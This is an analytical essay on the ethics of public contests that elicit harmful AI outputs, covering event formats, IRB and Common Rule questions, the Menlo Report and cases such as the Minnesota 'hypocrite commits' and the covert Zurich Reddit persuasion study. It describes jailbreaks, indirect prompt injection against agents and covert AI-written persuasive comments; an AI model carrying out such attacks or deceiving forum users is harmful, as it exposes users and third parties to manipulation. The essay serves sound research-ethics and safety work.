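# Research ethics for public events that deliberately elicit harmful AI outputs

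## What these events are and who can be harmed

A public elicitation event is an event or online contest where people outside the company that built an AI model are invited to try to make it produce harmful outputs. Participants may be students, lawyers or professional hackers. They type to a chatbot, or set traps for an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer for its user), and try to get outputs such as hate speech, false claims about a politician or instructions for a crime. Judges read the submissions and decide which ones count. Governments, AI companies and nonprofits have run or paid for such events since 2023, for research, safety testing or public education, and many of the events offer prizes. The ethical difficulty is that organisers ask members of the public to generate material that developers try to keep their models from producing, and ask other people to read it.

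These events use red-teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an adversary who tries to make it fail. The practice goes back to military war games and the Catholic Church's devil's advocates, according to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a February 2025 report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues from the research institute Data & Society and the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. In computer security, a red team examines a whole organisation, including its people, procedures and machines. AI developers use the term more narrowly. CSET (2024), a think tank at Georgetown University, reported from that year's DEF CON hacking conference that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for testing a model by prompting it.

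A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or set it to refuse, but models can also produce harmful outputs without one. *Generative Red Team Recap*, by AI Village, the hacker group that co-organised DEF CON's first such contest, describes an image model that produced not-safe-for-work pictures from the prompt "good nurses". In a rehearsal, a text model turned a remark about the ages of someone's children into a detailed kidnapping story. So participants cannot always predict what they will see, even when they have chosen the topic.

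### The main formats

In a timed on-site contest, people sit at laptops and attempt a set of challenges within a time limit. At DEF CON in Las Vegas in August 2023, 2,244 people tested models from eight developers and held 17,469 conversations with them, according to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Each participant had 50 minutes for 21 challenges. One challenge was to make a model get a sum wrong, and another was to make it assert that some group of people is worth less than others. Judges awarded points, and the three highest scorers each won a graphics processor.

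A year later the same conference hosted a reporting-based bug hunt. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) counts 495 participants and 200 reports, all on one model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. A single striking output was supposed to earn nothing; participants had to show, with a body of evidence, that the model departed from its own documentation. Most submissions still targeted guardrails and harmful outputs. During the first day the judges added a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts, alongside the $500 bounty for systematic failures. They received so many jailbreaks that by the end of the day they had barred jailbreaks from the smaller bounty. An organiser's prize rules partly determine how much harmful text people produce.

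Anyone with a browser can join an open online arena. The 2023 HackAPrompt contest drew over 2,800 people from more than 50 countries and collected over 600,000 prompts (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023, *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*). The security company Gray Swan has run a standing Arena since September 2024. It relaunched the site for AI agents on 20 October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes and a community of about 15,000 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The relaunch contest was about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or forum post that an agent will read while doing a task. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the co-sponsor Reflection AI, lists six earlier rounds on the same theme since late 2025.

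Online events can also concentrate the work among fewer people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers an earlier Arena contest in which 464 people produced 271,588 chats over about two weeks, an average of about 585 each. At DEF CON 2023, the average was eight conversations. The two counts may use slightly different units, but that would not explain such a large gap. The organiser of an online arena also cannot see who is tired or upset.

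In an invited contest, the organiser picks the participants. In November 2024, IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, brought together 54 specialists in language and culture from nine Asian countries. IMDA's *Stress-testing AI* describes how they tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, and how 308 more people joined an online round in December. Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) puts the total at over 350. The next edition, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), had over 80 participants from 14 countries and tested AI applications for data leaks instead of stereotypes.

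### How they differ from hacking contests

In an ordinary "capture the flag" hacking contest, the flag is typically a string of characters that the organisers have hidden on a machine. The string is harmless, and software can check it. In HackAPrompt, contestants similarly had to make a model print the phrase "I have been PWNED" or reveal a hidden key. Schulhoff and colleagues chose these targets partly because a computer could score them and partly to avoid generating truly harmful content.

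Most elicitation events have no such stand-in. The harmful result is itself content, which someone must read, store and perhaps publish. AI Village borrowed much of its plan from a lab at DEF CON where hackers probe medical devices, but says the main difference is that "we're asking for content that could harm people." Deliberately eliciting hate speech from a model on the premises would have broken the conference's code of conduct, so the group asked DEF CON for approval before putting much effort into planning.

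Reviewing the outputs takes more work than a newcomer might expect, because harmfulness is a matter of judgment. According to McGregor and colleagues, the judges at DEF CON 2024 had to consider why a user might want the information, whether a depiction that is taboo in one country is acceptable in another, and whether a chemical formula belonged to a dangerous or illegal substance. CSET saw them work nonstop through the weekend. At a rehearsal for the 2023 contest, at Howard University, participants generated about 10,000 outputs in an hour and submitted a few hundred, which kept one grader busy for every five participants. An organiser there lacked the cultural background to grade several of the submissions.

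For fairness, the software used in 2024 kept every prompt and output, so that no participant could show only the failures. That record also contains any harmful text the event produced. The organisers of both DEF CON 2023 and HackAPrompt planned from the outset to release data to others.

### Why organisers invite the public, and an objection

Organisers most often say they hold these events to involve a wider range of people. The staff of an AI company cannot foresee everything that will mislead or insult people elsewhere. "We can't rely on a small group that lacks the context of our lives," said Austin Carson, whose nonprofit SeedAI co-organised the 2023 contest, in the Business Wire release. Singapore's specialists demonstrated this when they got models to call people in Shanghai cunning and to assign lower-caste Indians to manual work. Open events also find unexpected talent, such as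 the lawyer from Melbourne who was the best performer on Gray Swan's original Arena. Other organisers care more about teaching, since a person who has made a chatbot say whatever they wanted may trust it less afterwards. McGregor and colleagues also argue that if citizens do not test AI systems, they will in effect become the companies' test subjects.

Some people in the field doubt the case for recruiting a broad range of participants. One governance expert complained to Singh and colleagues that AI red-teaming relies on people picked off the street, with no training in testing, and asked why anyone should believe their results. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that attacking agents now takes considerably more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are able and willing to do the testing. A broad range of participants seems most valuable in tests for bias and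 misinformation, where a participant's background is the relevant expertise. It is a weaker reason to open a contest on hijacking software agents to the public.

The Data & Society report raises a different objection, about what the public gains. Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three events: DEF CON 2023, a January 2024 test of election misinformation, and a February 2024 event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. They ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". Their analysis leans towards the second answer for events that consist only of prompting. Such events let people evaluate systems that companies have already built, but give them no say over systems still in development. Participants' concerns become labelled data for the next model. *Experimental Publics*, a later paper on the same practice,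 draws a related distinction between instrumental feedback, which roughly means feedback that helps improve a product, and deliberative feedback, in which people debate how such systems should be governed.

A community college student who took part at DEF CON feared that companies which appear to be gathering feedback are "just harvesting data", and that some people take part without the knowledge to consent. She also credited the event with changing who has power over AI. The study can establish that such concerns exist but not how common they are, because the researchers recruited through their own networks and then through their interviewees' contacts. The researchers also had ties to the 2023 contest through the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which had helped to host it.

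The prize money lends some support to the objection. The three graphics processors at DEF CON 2023 retailed for about $4,500 each, or roughly $6 per participant in total, and three people won all of it. Many participants came for fun or to learn, and a low payout does not wrong them. But with a payout this low, an organiser cannot treat prizes as payment for data and has to say openly what the sponsors will receive.

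### Who can come to harm

Participants are the most directly exposed to harmful content because they write the prompts and see every reply. AI Village reported that nobody at DEF CON 2023 asked for the therapist the organisers had on call. This is mildly reassuring about text, but people who are upset do not always ask for help. Participants can also lose privacy. At the same event, a hurried fix for a login fault sent email addresses and passwords to the organisers' security logs. The organisers then removed the passwords.

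Judges have less control than participants over what they see. A participant can drop a topic or leave a challenge, but a judge reads whatever comes next in the queue, which participants have already selected for being harmful.

Bystanders include conference visitors, volunteers and anyone else who can see a screen. DEF CON attracts many teenagers, which was one reason the organisers worried about age-appropriate content. In an online arena, a bystander may be a child or flatmate in the participant's home.

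People named in prompts are usually absent and have not given consent. One of the 2023 challenges asked for false information about a political event or figure. Schulhoff and colleagues warn that techniques like those their contestants found could be used to extract a named patient's medical details from a model trained on medical records. When the target is a group, as in the challenge about people's relative worth, its members may be in the room.

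Developers risk embarrassment, and fear of it nearly stopped the DEF CON contest from taking place. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew heavy hostile publicity, the interested companies withdrew, and by the end of January AI Village had decided to cancel. The companies returned after a successful trial and with White House support, on terms that included hiding the models' identities.

The wider public can be harmed if a result works outside the event. Correct weapons instructions or a reusable jailbreak can endanger people with no connection to the contest. Fixing the model may be slow or only partly effective; a practitioner told Singh and colleagues that AI models have no equivalent of the definitive software patch. Agents can also cause harm through their actions. *Beam Model Technical Report* lists data theft, data destruction and unintended payments among the outcomes that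 Arena participants try to cause. Gray Swan confines these attempts to simulated environments.

### A hypothetical event

A hypothetical two-day event illustrates the decisions an organiser faces. Three hundred adults each spend one 50-minute session trying to elicit harmful outputs from four models. Thirty judges read their 1,000 submissions, and a university team studies the logs afterwards.

If one judge reads each submission, each judge in the hypothetical event would read about 33. AI Village concluded from its rehearsal that final grades need more than one reviewer, and having two judges read each submission would double the load to about 67. At the DEF CON 2023 rate of about 73 messages a person, the event's logs would contain about 22,000 messages between participants and models, in about 2,300 conversations. Judges would never see most of those messages, so the university team could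 be the first people other than the participants to read them.

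## Deciding whether the event is human-subjects research

A contest and a study of its participants can fall under different rules, even when both involve the same people and prompts. The question arises in the hypothetical event because a university team plans to study the logs. For a US event, the answer depends on the Common Rule, the regulation that defines human-subjects research and sets out when it needs review by an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that most research universities have. The full text is in *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), one of many federal agencies that apply the rule.

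### The Common Rule test

The first question is whether the activity is research. The regulation defines research as a systematic investigation, which can include testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The organiser's purpose therefore matters. An organiser who runs a contest to teach students, award prizes and send a list of faults to the developers is not trying to establish anything general, but one who plans from the start to publish a paper about the results probably is. Calling the event a competition makes no difference, because a programme with another purpose can still contain research. The definition excludes some activities, such as journalism about specific individuals and operational work that an agency authorises for national security. The national security exclusion could matter if a defence agency held an event to test its own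 systems.

Research on AI models is human-subjects research only if it involves a human subject, meaning a living individual "about whom" an investigator obtains information in one of two ways. The investigator may interact with the person, or alter the person's surroundings for the study, and then analyse the information this produces. Or the investigator may obtain, use or generate identifiable private information, which is information that the person can reasonably expect to stay private and that the investigator can readily link to them.

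Anonymous logs take a study outside the rule only if the researchers have no contact with participants. Researchers who run the contest themselves interact with participants, so information about those participants counts even without a name attached. People who never attended can also become subjects. A researcher who got a model to reveal a named patient's medical record, and then studied the record, would hold identifiable private information about that patient.

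Some research on people is exempt from most of the rule. One exemption covers educational tests, surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour. Interviews with participants after a contest could qualify, but the contest itself fits poorly. Harvard University's *Revised Rule Exempt Categories* allows a task under this exemption only as part of an educational test, and does not allow researchers to add other interventions.

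Another exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. HHS gives playing an online game as an example, which closely resembles a prompting contest. But the intervention must be brief and harmless, and the investigator must have "no reason to think the subjects will find the interventions offensive or embarrassing". An organiser who asks people to elicit racial abuse has an obvious reason to think they will. A short contest in which people try to make a model print a harmless phrase, as in HackAPrompt, fits the exemption much better. Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions* advises reviewers to consider whether the research could offend or harm any prospective participant, so it is not enough that most hackers would be unbothered.

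Even a benign intervention needs a privacy safeguard. The researchers can record data in a form that does not readily identify anyone, or show that disclosure would not expose participants to legal liability or damage their reputation or job prospects. Otherwise, an IRB must conduct a limited review of the privacy protections. Transcripts of people trying to win a hate-speech challenge could easily damage their reputations, so the organiser could not claim that disclosure would be harmless.

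Research that only analyses existing logs is exempt if the logs are already public, or if the researchers record no identifying information and neither contact nor re-identify anyone. If the researchers never receive identifiable data, they are not studying human subjects as the rule defines them.

Finally, the Common Rule applies only to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, including research abroad. It usually doesn't cover an event that a company or nonprofit pays for itself. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) therefore overstates the law when it says that US researchers who involve human subjects are "legally required to consult an institutional review board". However, many universities review all their research on people, whoever funds it. The Common Rule also leaves state law in force, and Maryland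 extends the federal requirements to all human-subjects research in the state.

The exemptions may soon widen. HHS said in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* that it was considering a revision that would exempt more low-risk research and reduce the burden on investigators. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* from APLU, an association of public universities, lists a rule on exemptions and IRB oversight at the proposal stage. An organiser planning an event for 2027 should check which version of the rules is in force.

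### Three versions of the hypothetical event

Suppose a federal agency funds the hypothetical event, so that the Common Rule applies to any research in it. Whether the event is human-subjects research then depends on what the organiser and the university team intend to learn.

| Version | Is it research? | Are there human subjects? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest only: the organiser awards prizes and reports faults to the developers | No | Does not arise | No IRB review |
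| Published logs: the organiser releases the 2,300 conversations with a paper on the models' weaknesses | Yes | Disputed; probably not, if the data and analysis concern only the models | The IRB confirms in writing that review is unnecessary |
| Study of participants: the university team compares how novices and experts attack the models | Yes | Yes | IRB review, unless the challenges are mild enough for an exemption |

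The plan to publish makes the contest research, and the timing of that plan matters. The organisers of DEF CON 2023 and HackAPrompt, for example, could not have claimed that they decided to publish only after the event.

A very small change can make a study of models partly a study of people. A paper on model weaknesses is partly about participants if it includes even one comparison of lawyers with programmers. If the team measures how often two judges disagree about the same output, the judges may be subjects too. A team that decides to study human subjects partway through a project must get approval before making the change. For federally supported research that needs review, HHS does not allow work to begin until the institution has certified the IRB's approval.

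One experienced reviewer can approve a study without a meeting of the full board if the study carries no more than minimal risk and falls in a category on a federal list. Minimal risk means harm or discomfort no greater than people meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Whether an hour of eliciting hate speech meets that standard depends on the content and the person, and an IRB would want to see the challenges before deciding.

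A European or British committee would instead start by asking whether the research involves human participants or their personal data. UK universities generally require ethics review of research that does, whoever funds it, so their committees have less reason to argue about whether an answer is "about" the person who gave it. Data protection law applies separately. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK counterpart, information relating to an identifiable person is personal data whether or not it is private. Logs kept under a pseudonym normally remain personal data for anyone who can look up the name. The organiser of a contest that involves no research would therefore still have legal duties over its logs.

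### Are participants subjects or workers?

The uncertain case in the table is the contest with published logs. Machine-learning researchers have already argued about a similar case, which is whether crowdworkers are research subjects or workers helping with the research. Crowdworkers do small tasks online, and researchers often pay them to label or write the text used to train and test models.

In *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022), Divyansh Kaushik, Zachary Lipton and Alex John London base their best argument on the words "about whom" in the definition of a human subject. Someone who labels photographs of birds gives the researcher information about birds, and the researcher may interact with that worker without learning, or wanting to learn, anything about them. The worker becomes a subject when the researcher studies the worker, for example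 by asking whether age affects the labels. On this reading, a participant who finds a jailbreak resembles a software tester, because the information is about the software.

*Beyond Fair Pay* (2021), by Boaz Shmueli and colleagues, argues that the drafters of the Common Rule did not anticipate online crowdsourcing, and that language researchers have mostly treated the ethics of crowdsourcing as a question of pay. Its best argument is that the task itself can harm workers. Whatever the researcher intends to analyse, reading abusive text may distress a worker, and writing text may reveal something private about them. The paper recommends that researchers assess these risks against the principles of the Belmont Report, the 1979 US statement of research ethics on which the Common Rule draws.

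Kaushik and colleagues have the better reading of the regulation, since "about whom" must exclude some cases. But they also found a loophole in it that elicitation events could easily use. An organiser could collect prompts along with each participant's age and occupation, analyse only the models, and release the data without names. Another team could then use the release to study how age and occupation affect the way people attack models. No IRB would have to review either project, because the organiser did not study people and the later team neither interacted with them nor received identifiable information. A single team doing both would need to ask an IRB.

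Elicitation participants also have fewer protections than crowdworkers. A crowdworker whom the research rules do not cover can at least expect a wage, but most people at DEF CON 2023 were unpaid, so classing them as workers would not have given them a worker's protections. What participants type is also often more personal than a label for a bird. IMDA chose its specialists for their knowledge of their own cultures, and a study comparing their judgments by country would be hard to describe as only about models. For these reasons, Shmueli and colleagues offer the better guide to an organiser's duties, even where their approach goes further than the law requires.

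### The "hypocrite commits" case

An experiment at the University of Minnesota shows how a project can pass the Common Rule test and still wrong people. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu used false names to send patches to Linux maintainers, who review proposed changes to the core of the operating system. Each patch seemed to fix a small fault but was meant to introduce a security weakness. The researchers called these patches "hypocrite commits" and reported three attempts in their paper. They said they emailed maintainers who approved a patch to point out the flaw before the patch could enter the code.

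Wu and Lu did not consult the university's IRB before sending the patches. They applied afterward, and by December 2020 the board had determined that the work was not human research. The researchers called its letter an exemption, which is a different finding, because exempt research does involve human subjects. In a clarification that month, they wrote that they had not thought of the study as human research, and said they had learned to leave that decision to the IRB.

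The dispute grew in April 2021, when another member of Lu's group sent patches that senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman believed were part of a new experiment. He stopped accepting contributions from the university and proposed removing its earlier ones. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. In May the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported that maintainers had caught or ignored all the invalid patches in the original experiment. By then developers were rechecking more than 400 of the university's past contributions, and most turned out to be sound.

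Wu and Lu had a reason to keep the test secret, since maintainers who knew about it would have looked harder at every patch. But companies have the same problem when they hire someone to test their staff, and they solve it by getting a manager's permission without telling the staff. Wu and Lu could have asked the project's leaders for permission in the same way.

The IRB could reasonably have called the maintainers human subjects. The researchers argued that they were studying the patching process and collecting no data about individuals, but they wrote to particular people, deceived them and recorded whether they noticed. This looks like information obtained through interaction. Even so, a full review would have covered only part of the problem, because the Common Rule's approval criteria concern risks to subjects. They do not require a board to weigh the risk to millions of Linux users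 if a bad patch slips through, or the damage to a project that depends on trust between strangers.

The same gap exists at elicitation events. An IRB could correctly find that a paper on model weaknesses involves no human subjects, while thirty judges spend a weekend reading the most abusive text that 300 people could produce. The organiser would then know that the regulation didn't apply, but still not know whether the judges were safe. The Menlo Report, a 2012 US statement of ethical principles for research on information and communication technology, covers harm to a wider set of people.

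### Covert persuasion on Reddit

In a later case, the ethics committee looked at the project before it began. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested how persuasive AI models were by using them to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The forum's users did not know they were arguing with software. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. In one version of the experiment, a model guessed a user's age, gender and politics from their past posts and then tailored the argument.

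A faculty ethics committee had considered the project in April 2024. According to the university, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their method better, inform participants as far as possible and comply with the platform's rules. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI-generated comments, but the researchers were able to go ahead because the committee's opinion was only advisory. Swiss law requires approval for research on disease and on the workings of the human body, but not for a study of online persuasion. Under the Common Rule, by contrast, an IRB can require changes, refuse approval or suspend a study, and university officials cannot overrule a refusal.

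The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and asked the university to prevent publication. They also complained that the researchers had added the tailored arguments without going back to the committee. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, but at first said that the project had produced important insights, its risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment deeply wrong, both morally and legally, and the company prepared legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish.

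The researchers argued that the experiment needed unsuspecting users, that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that they had checked each comment before posting it. The moderators replied that OpenAI had already tested persuasion with material from the same forum without experimenting on its users. That reply is strong but incomplete, because a test on copied posts cannot show how people behave in a live argument. The researchers did not, however, have permission from anyone who could speak for the forum. Organizers of an elicitation event have less excuse for secrecy than those who ran either of these studies, because participants know they are attacking a model and came to do so.

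### Hacking studies with review and consent

Other researchers have studied hackers who agreed to be studied, and have sometimes misled them. Hitaj, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense*, tested whether planted log entries could lure attackers towards a dead end. They ran capture-the-flag contests at security conferences in Bangkok and Turin, with funding from the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. An IRB at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition approved the procedures beforehand. The institute was part of the larger project team but did not help analyse the data.

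Only people who had consented could play. The consent form covered the purpose of the research, the schedule, the risks and the handling of data. Software recorded every keystroke, clipboard contents and a video of the screen. To offset this close monitoring, the team collected no names, email addresses or existing hacker handles, and gave each player a random handle and password. Players could leave at any time and could later ask the team to delete their data. The three top scorers won gift cards worth $400, $300 and $100, and anyone who finished a personality assessment during the conference received $25.

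This is close to the third version of the hypothetical event, and it weakens the claim that consent makes such research impossible. People who knew they were in a study still fell for some of the traps. In one challenge at the Bangkok conference, players who saw the misleading logs spent about 31 seconds on the useless pages, compared with less than 10 seconds for the others. The evidence is weak, since times varied widely and the logs had no significant effect on which page players tried first. But this weakness came from noisy data and differences between the challenges, and Hitaj and colleagues did not attribute it to the consent form.

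In other cases, researchers studied people from a contest without making the contest itself an experiment. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues, 2021) describes focus groups with 17 members of the top five teams in picoCTF, a contest in which 18,201 teams had solved at least one problem. The university's IRB approved the study in advance, and the researchers obtained written consent from each participant and from the parents of minors. Before each session, they explained again how they would keep the data and how to withdraw. They did not pay participants. Only the 17 people they questioned were research subjects, so they did not need consent from the contest's other players.

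In an even smaller British example, Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) obtained full ethical approval at the University of Warwick for the three interviews with players and organisers in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*. The interviews might well have been exempt in the United States. The researchers obtained written consent and stored the recordings apart from the list that matched pseudonyms to names. Because a pseudonym gives little protection in a community where everyone knows everyone, they also removed nationalities, exact years of experience and the names of events, and separated memorable quotations from incidents that a reader might recognise. A team publishing logs from an elicitation event would face the same problem with its best-known competitors, whose style of attack may identify them.

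These examples may not be typical of the field. Albert and colleagues examined seven papers in which researchers wore hats, shirts or glasses designed to fool image-recognition systems. None of the papers discussed consent procedures or formal approval, and only one mentioned possible harm to participants. Some of the researchers may have had approval and not reported it, but Albert and colleagues suggest that people who test on themselves and their friends do not think of either as research participants. Organisers who recruit from their own hacking community could easily make the same mistake.

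### How much an IRB can add

The complaint that boards lack technical knowledge is partly justified. Albert and colleagues report that reviewers often lack training in this kind of research, and that they concentrate on privacy and give too little attention to fairness and discrimination. A board that does not know how Linux developers work may not see that an email to a maintainer is an experiment on a person. The regulation partly addresses this problem by allowing an IRB to invite outside experts, although they cannot vote. For an elicitation event, a board would need someone who understands what the models are likely to produce and someone who understands the distress that reading it can cause.

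Critics also complain that boards interfere where they are not needed. The historian Zachary Schrag argued in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that US regulators extended rules made for medicine to social research without good evidence that such research was harming people. A board could slow down an elicitation event, for example by asking to approve every challenge in advance when the organiser needs to change them overnight. HHS also tells boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, so a board that refused approval because criminals might one day use a published jailbreak could be exceeding its remit. A reviewer with security expertise and the authority to delay publication should consider that danger instead.

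The case for review is strongest when researchers study the participants, because researchers want the data and are poor judges of the burden on the people who provide it. What happened at Minnesota and Zurich supports this, even though review didn't prevent the harm in either place, because the Minnesota researchers sought it too late and the Zurich researchers received sensible advice that nobody could enforce. For a contest with no research in it, an IRB has little to offer, and a psychologist and a security specialist would be more useful to the organiser.

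In the hypothetical event, the university team should write to its IRB before the first session. The team should describe how it plans to analyse the logs, say whether it will compare participants or judges, and attach the challenges. If the board replies that no review is necessary, the organiser still has to decide how much abusive text each judge will read.

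## Weighing harms with the ethics of security research

Computer-security researchers often do work that can hurt people who are not research subjects. They may accidentally spread malicious software they are studying, or help a thief by publishing a flaw. A working group with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security wrote *The Menlo Report* (2012), with David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally as lead authors, to give ethical guidance for this kind of work. The report gives organisers of elicitation events a method for weighing such harms.

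### The Menlo and Belmont principles

The working group started from the Belmont Report of 1979, which set out three principles for medical and behavioural research. Respect for persons means that people take part voluntarily once they understand the risks, and that those who cannot decide for themselves get extra protection. Beneficence means doing no harm where possible, and otherwise maximizing likely benefits and minimizing likely harms. Justice means distributing burdens and benefits fairly, so researchers should not choose people merely because they are easy to reach, or put the risks on one group for the benefit of another.

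Dittrich and Kenneally kept these principles and added respect for law and public interest. Researchers should find out which laws and contracts apply to them, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do. This principle was implicit in the Belmont Report's treatment of beneficence, but a single internet study can fall under the laws of several countries, which may conflict. A researcher who cannot obey them all, or who thinks a law works against the public interest, must be able to justify the choice and accept the consequences.

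The bigger change was that Dittrich and Kenneally wanted reviewers to look for "activities having human-harming potential", whoever the humans are, whereas the Common Rule protects human subjects. Under their version of respect for persons, researchers must also consider people whom the research affects but does not study, such as the judges at an elicitation event.

The method begins with a list of everyone the research could affect, including researchers, users, the companies that own the systems, government bodies and society at large. The list also includes criminals, because they may use the results. For each group, the researcher then identifies possible benefits and harms, such as damage to privacy, reputation, finances, legal rights or emotional well-being. It helps to read the laws that apply and ask what interest each one protects.

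Researchers next weigh the risks to individuals against the benefits to society, and may not count their own publications as a benefit. They should take the care that a reasonable researcher would, but do not have to remove every risk. Finally, they plan for harm that happens anyway, for example by listing whom to notify, and prepare for unlikely but severe disasters.

The method has no rule for ranking the principles when they conflict, and no recommended means of enforcement. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security has since archived the document without replacing it. The study also reviewed all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024. Those that addressed ethics mostly reported board approval, protection of human subjects and disclosure of flaws, with little discussion of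 how harms and benefits balanced. An organiser will therefore find few published examples of the weighing step to copy.

### The hypothetical event, stakeholder by stakeholder

*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) treats identifying stakeholders as the first task and connects it to a study's methods. An organiser of the hypothetical event can identify them by following one prompt from start to finish, because new people come into contact with the text at almost every step. A participant types the prompt and a model replies, perhaps in view of someone at the next table. A judge reads the reply, the university team stores it, a developer receives a report, and somebody may publish it.

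| Stakeholder in the hypothetical event | Possible benefit | Possible harm | Mitigation to plan | Would a review confined to participants cover the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 participants | Learning how models fail; prizes | Distress; embarrassing transcripts | Freedom to stop; logs without names | Yes |
| 30 judges | Experience; perhaps pay | Reading 33 to 67 submissions each, with no choice of topic | Limits on reading; breaks | No, unless the team studies the judges |
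| University team | New knowledge | Reading conversations that no judge has screened | Shared reading; automatic sorting | No |
| Bystanders | Little | Seeing abusive text or images by accident | A closed room; screens out of view | No |
| People and groups named in prompts | Models that treat them better | False claims or slurs that survive in a dataset | No private individuals as targets; names removed | Only if the team studies private information about them |
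| Developers and sponsors | Reports of faults | Bad publicity; the cost of repairs | Private reports first | No |
| Users of the models | Safer models | Attacks that reuse a jailbreak from the event | Working prompts withheld | No |
| Criminals | A jailbreak that others found for them | Not applicable: their gain is the public's loss | Controlled access to the logs | No |

The mitigations can conflict in ways that an organiser who considered only participants would not notice. A second reading of each submission is fairer to participants but harder on the judges. Deleting the logs early would protect participants and anyone they named, but a developer may need the full conversation to reproduce a fault.

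The burdens are also uneven, since most of the benefit goes to developers and their users. Under the justice principle, the organiser could ask the developers to pay for the judges' support, and could consult members of a group before setting a challenge about that group.

Organisers can easily overestimate the benefits. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six red-teaming exercises and found that crowds with limited time tended to choose risks where attacks were easy, which could leave harder ones untested. The tenth version of a known jailbreak is of little use to a developer, but a judge still has to read it. Organisers should therefore ask developers beforehand which faults they already know about.

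### The Encore dispute

*Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2015) put the Menlo approach to a public test. The paper describes a way to find out which websites governments block without recruiting volunteers in the countries concerned. A site owner adds one line of code to a web page. When somebody opens the page, the code makes their browser try to fetch something, such as a small image, from a site that may be blocked, and then report whether it arrived. Visitors see none of this, and nobody asks for their consent. By January 2015 at least 17 site owners had installed the code, and the researchers had collected 141,626 measurements from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries, including China and Iran.

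The danger was that a government might notice a citizen's computer requesting a banned site and punish the citizen. The researchers made the riskiest measurements first, before they had thought through the risks. They began in March 2014 with a list of more than 300 web addresses, and in May, out of ethical concern, they cut it to a few sites. The published tests of real censorship covered only Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which browsers contact routinely because many pages include their buttons and videos.

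Georgia Tech's IRB had told Burnett and Feamster informally that Encore was not human-subjects research, and in September 2014 it formally declined to review the project. Princeton's board took the same view in February 2015, after Feamster had moved there. The boards reasoned that Encore did not collect or analyse personally identifiable information. This is a defensible reading of the Common Rule, since the data were mainly about censors. But Burnett and Feamster wrote that Encore was "clearly capable of exposing its users to some level of risk".

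The paper then went to SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks. Its programme committee, the researchers who choose the papers, accepted it but printed a statement of concern above the abstract. The committee would have rejected the paper unread if the authors had not consulted their IRBs, or if the boards had found the work unethical. The authors had consulted them, and the boards had made no such finding because they had declined to consider the question. The field also had no agreed rules for experiments on censorship. So the committee published the technical contribution, declined to endorse the experiments, and proposed that future studies should not expose users to an appreciable risk of substantial harm without their informed consent.

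Burnett and Feamster argued that consent was impractical because they would have had to explain web technology to strangers in many languages. They added that consent does not make anyone safer, and might harm visitors by making it harder to deny having asked for the banned page. Narayanan and Zevenbergen, in *No Encore for Encore*, answered that deniability may not protect someone in a country without fair trials. They also rejected the excuse that advertisers already do similar things to browsers, saying that researchers should not join an "ethical race to the bottom". On balance, though, they thought the benefits were significant and the researchers could reduce the harms.

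Consent lets the people in most danger refuse, which lowers the total harm, although Burnett and Feamster were right that it does not make any single request less dangerous. Participants in an elicitation event can refuse, but people named in prompts cannot. An organiser who wants to use those people as targets needs a better reason than the difficulty of asking them.

### Consequences and duties

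People who agree on the facts of a case like Encore can still disagree about what the researchers should have done. In *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023), Kohno, Acar and Loh trace many such disagreements to two ways of reasoning. A consequentialist chooses the option whose benefits most exceed its harms. A deontologist starts from duties and rights, and holds that some acts are wrong even when they would produce a better outcome.

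In their main example, researchers find a security flaw in a wireless medical implant, but the manufacturer has gone out of business and nobody can repair the software. By assumption, no attacker will ever use the flaw. The implant adds ten years to a patient's life, but some patients would have it removed if they heard about the flaw. The consequentialist keeps quiet, because disclosure would only cause fear and shorten lives. The deontologist discloses, because patients have a right to make an informed choice about their own bodies, even if most of them would rather not know.

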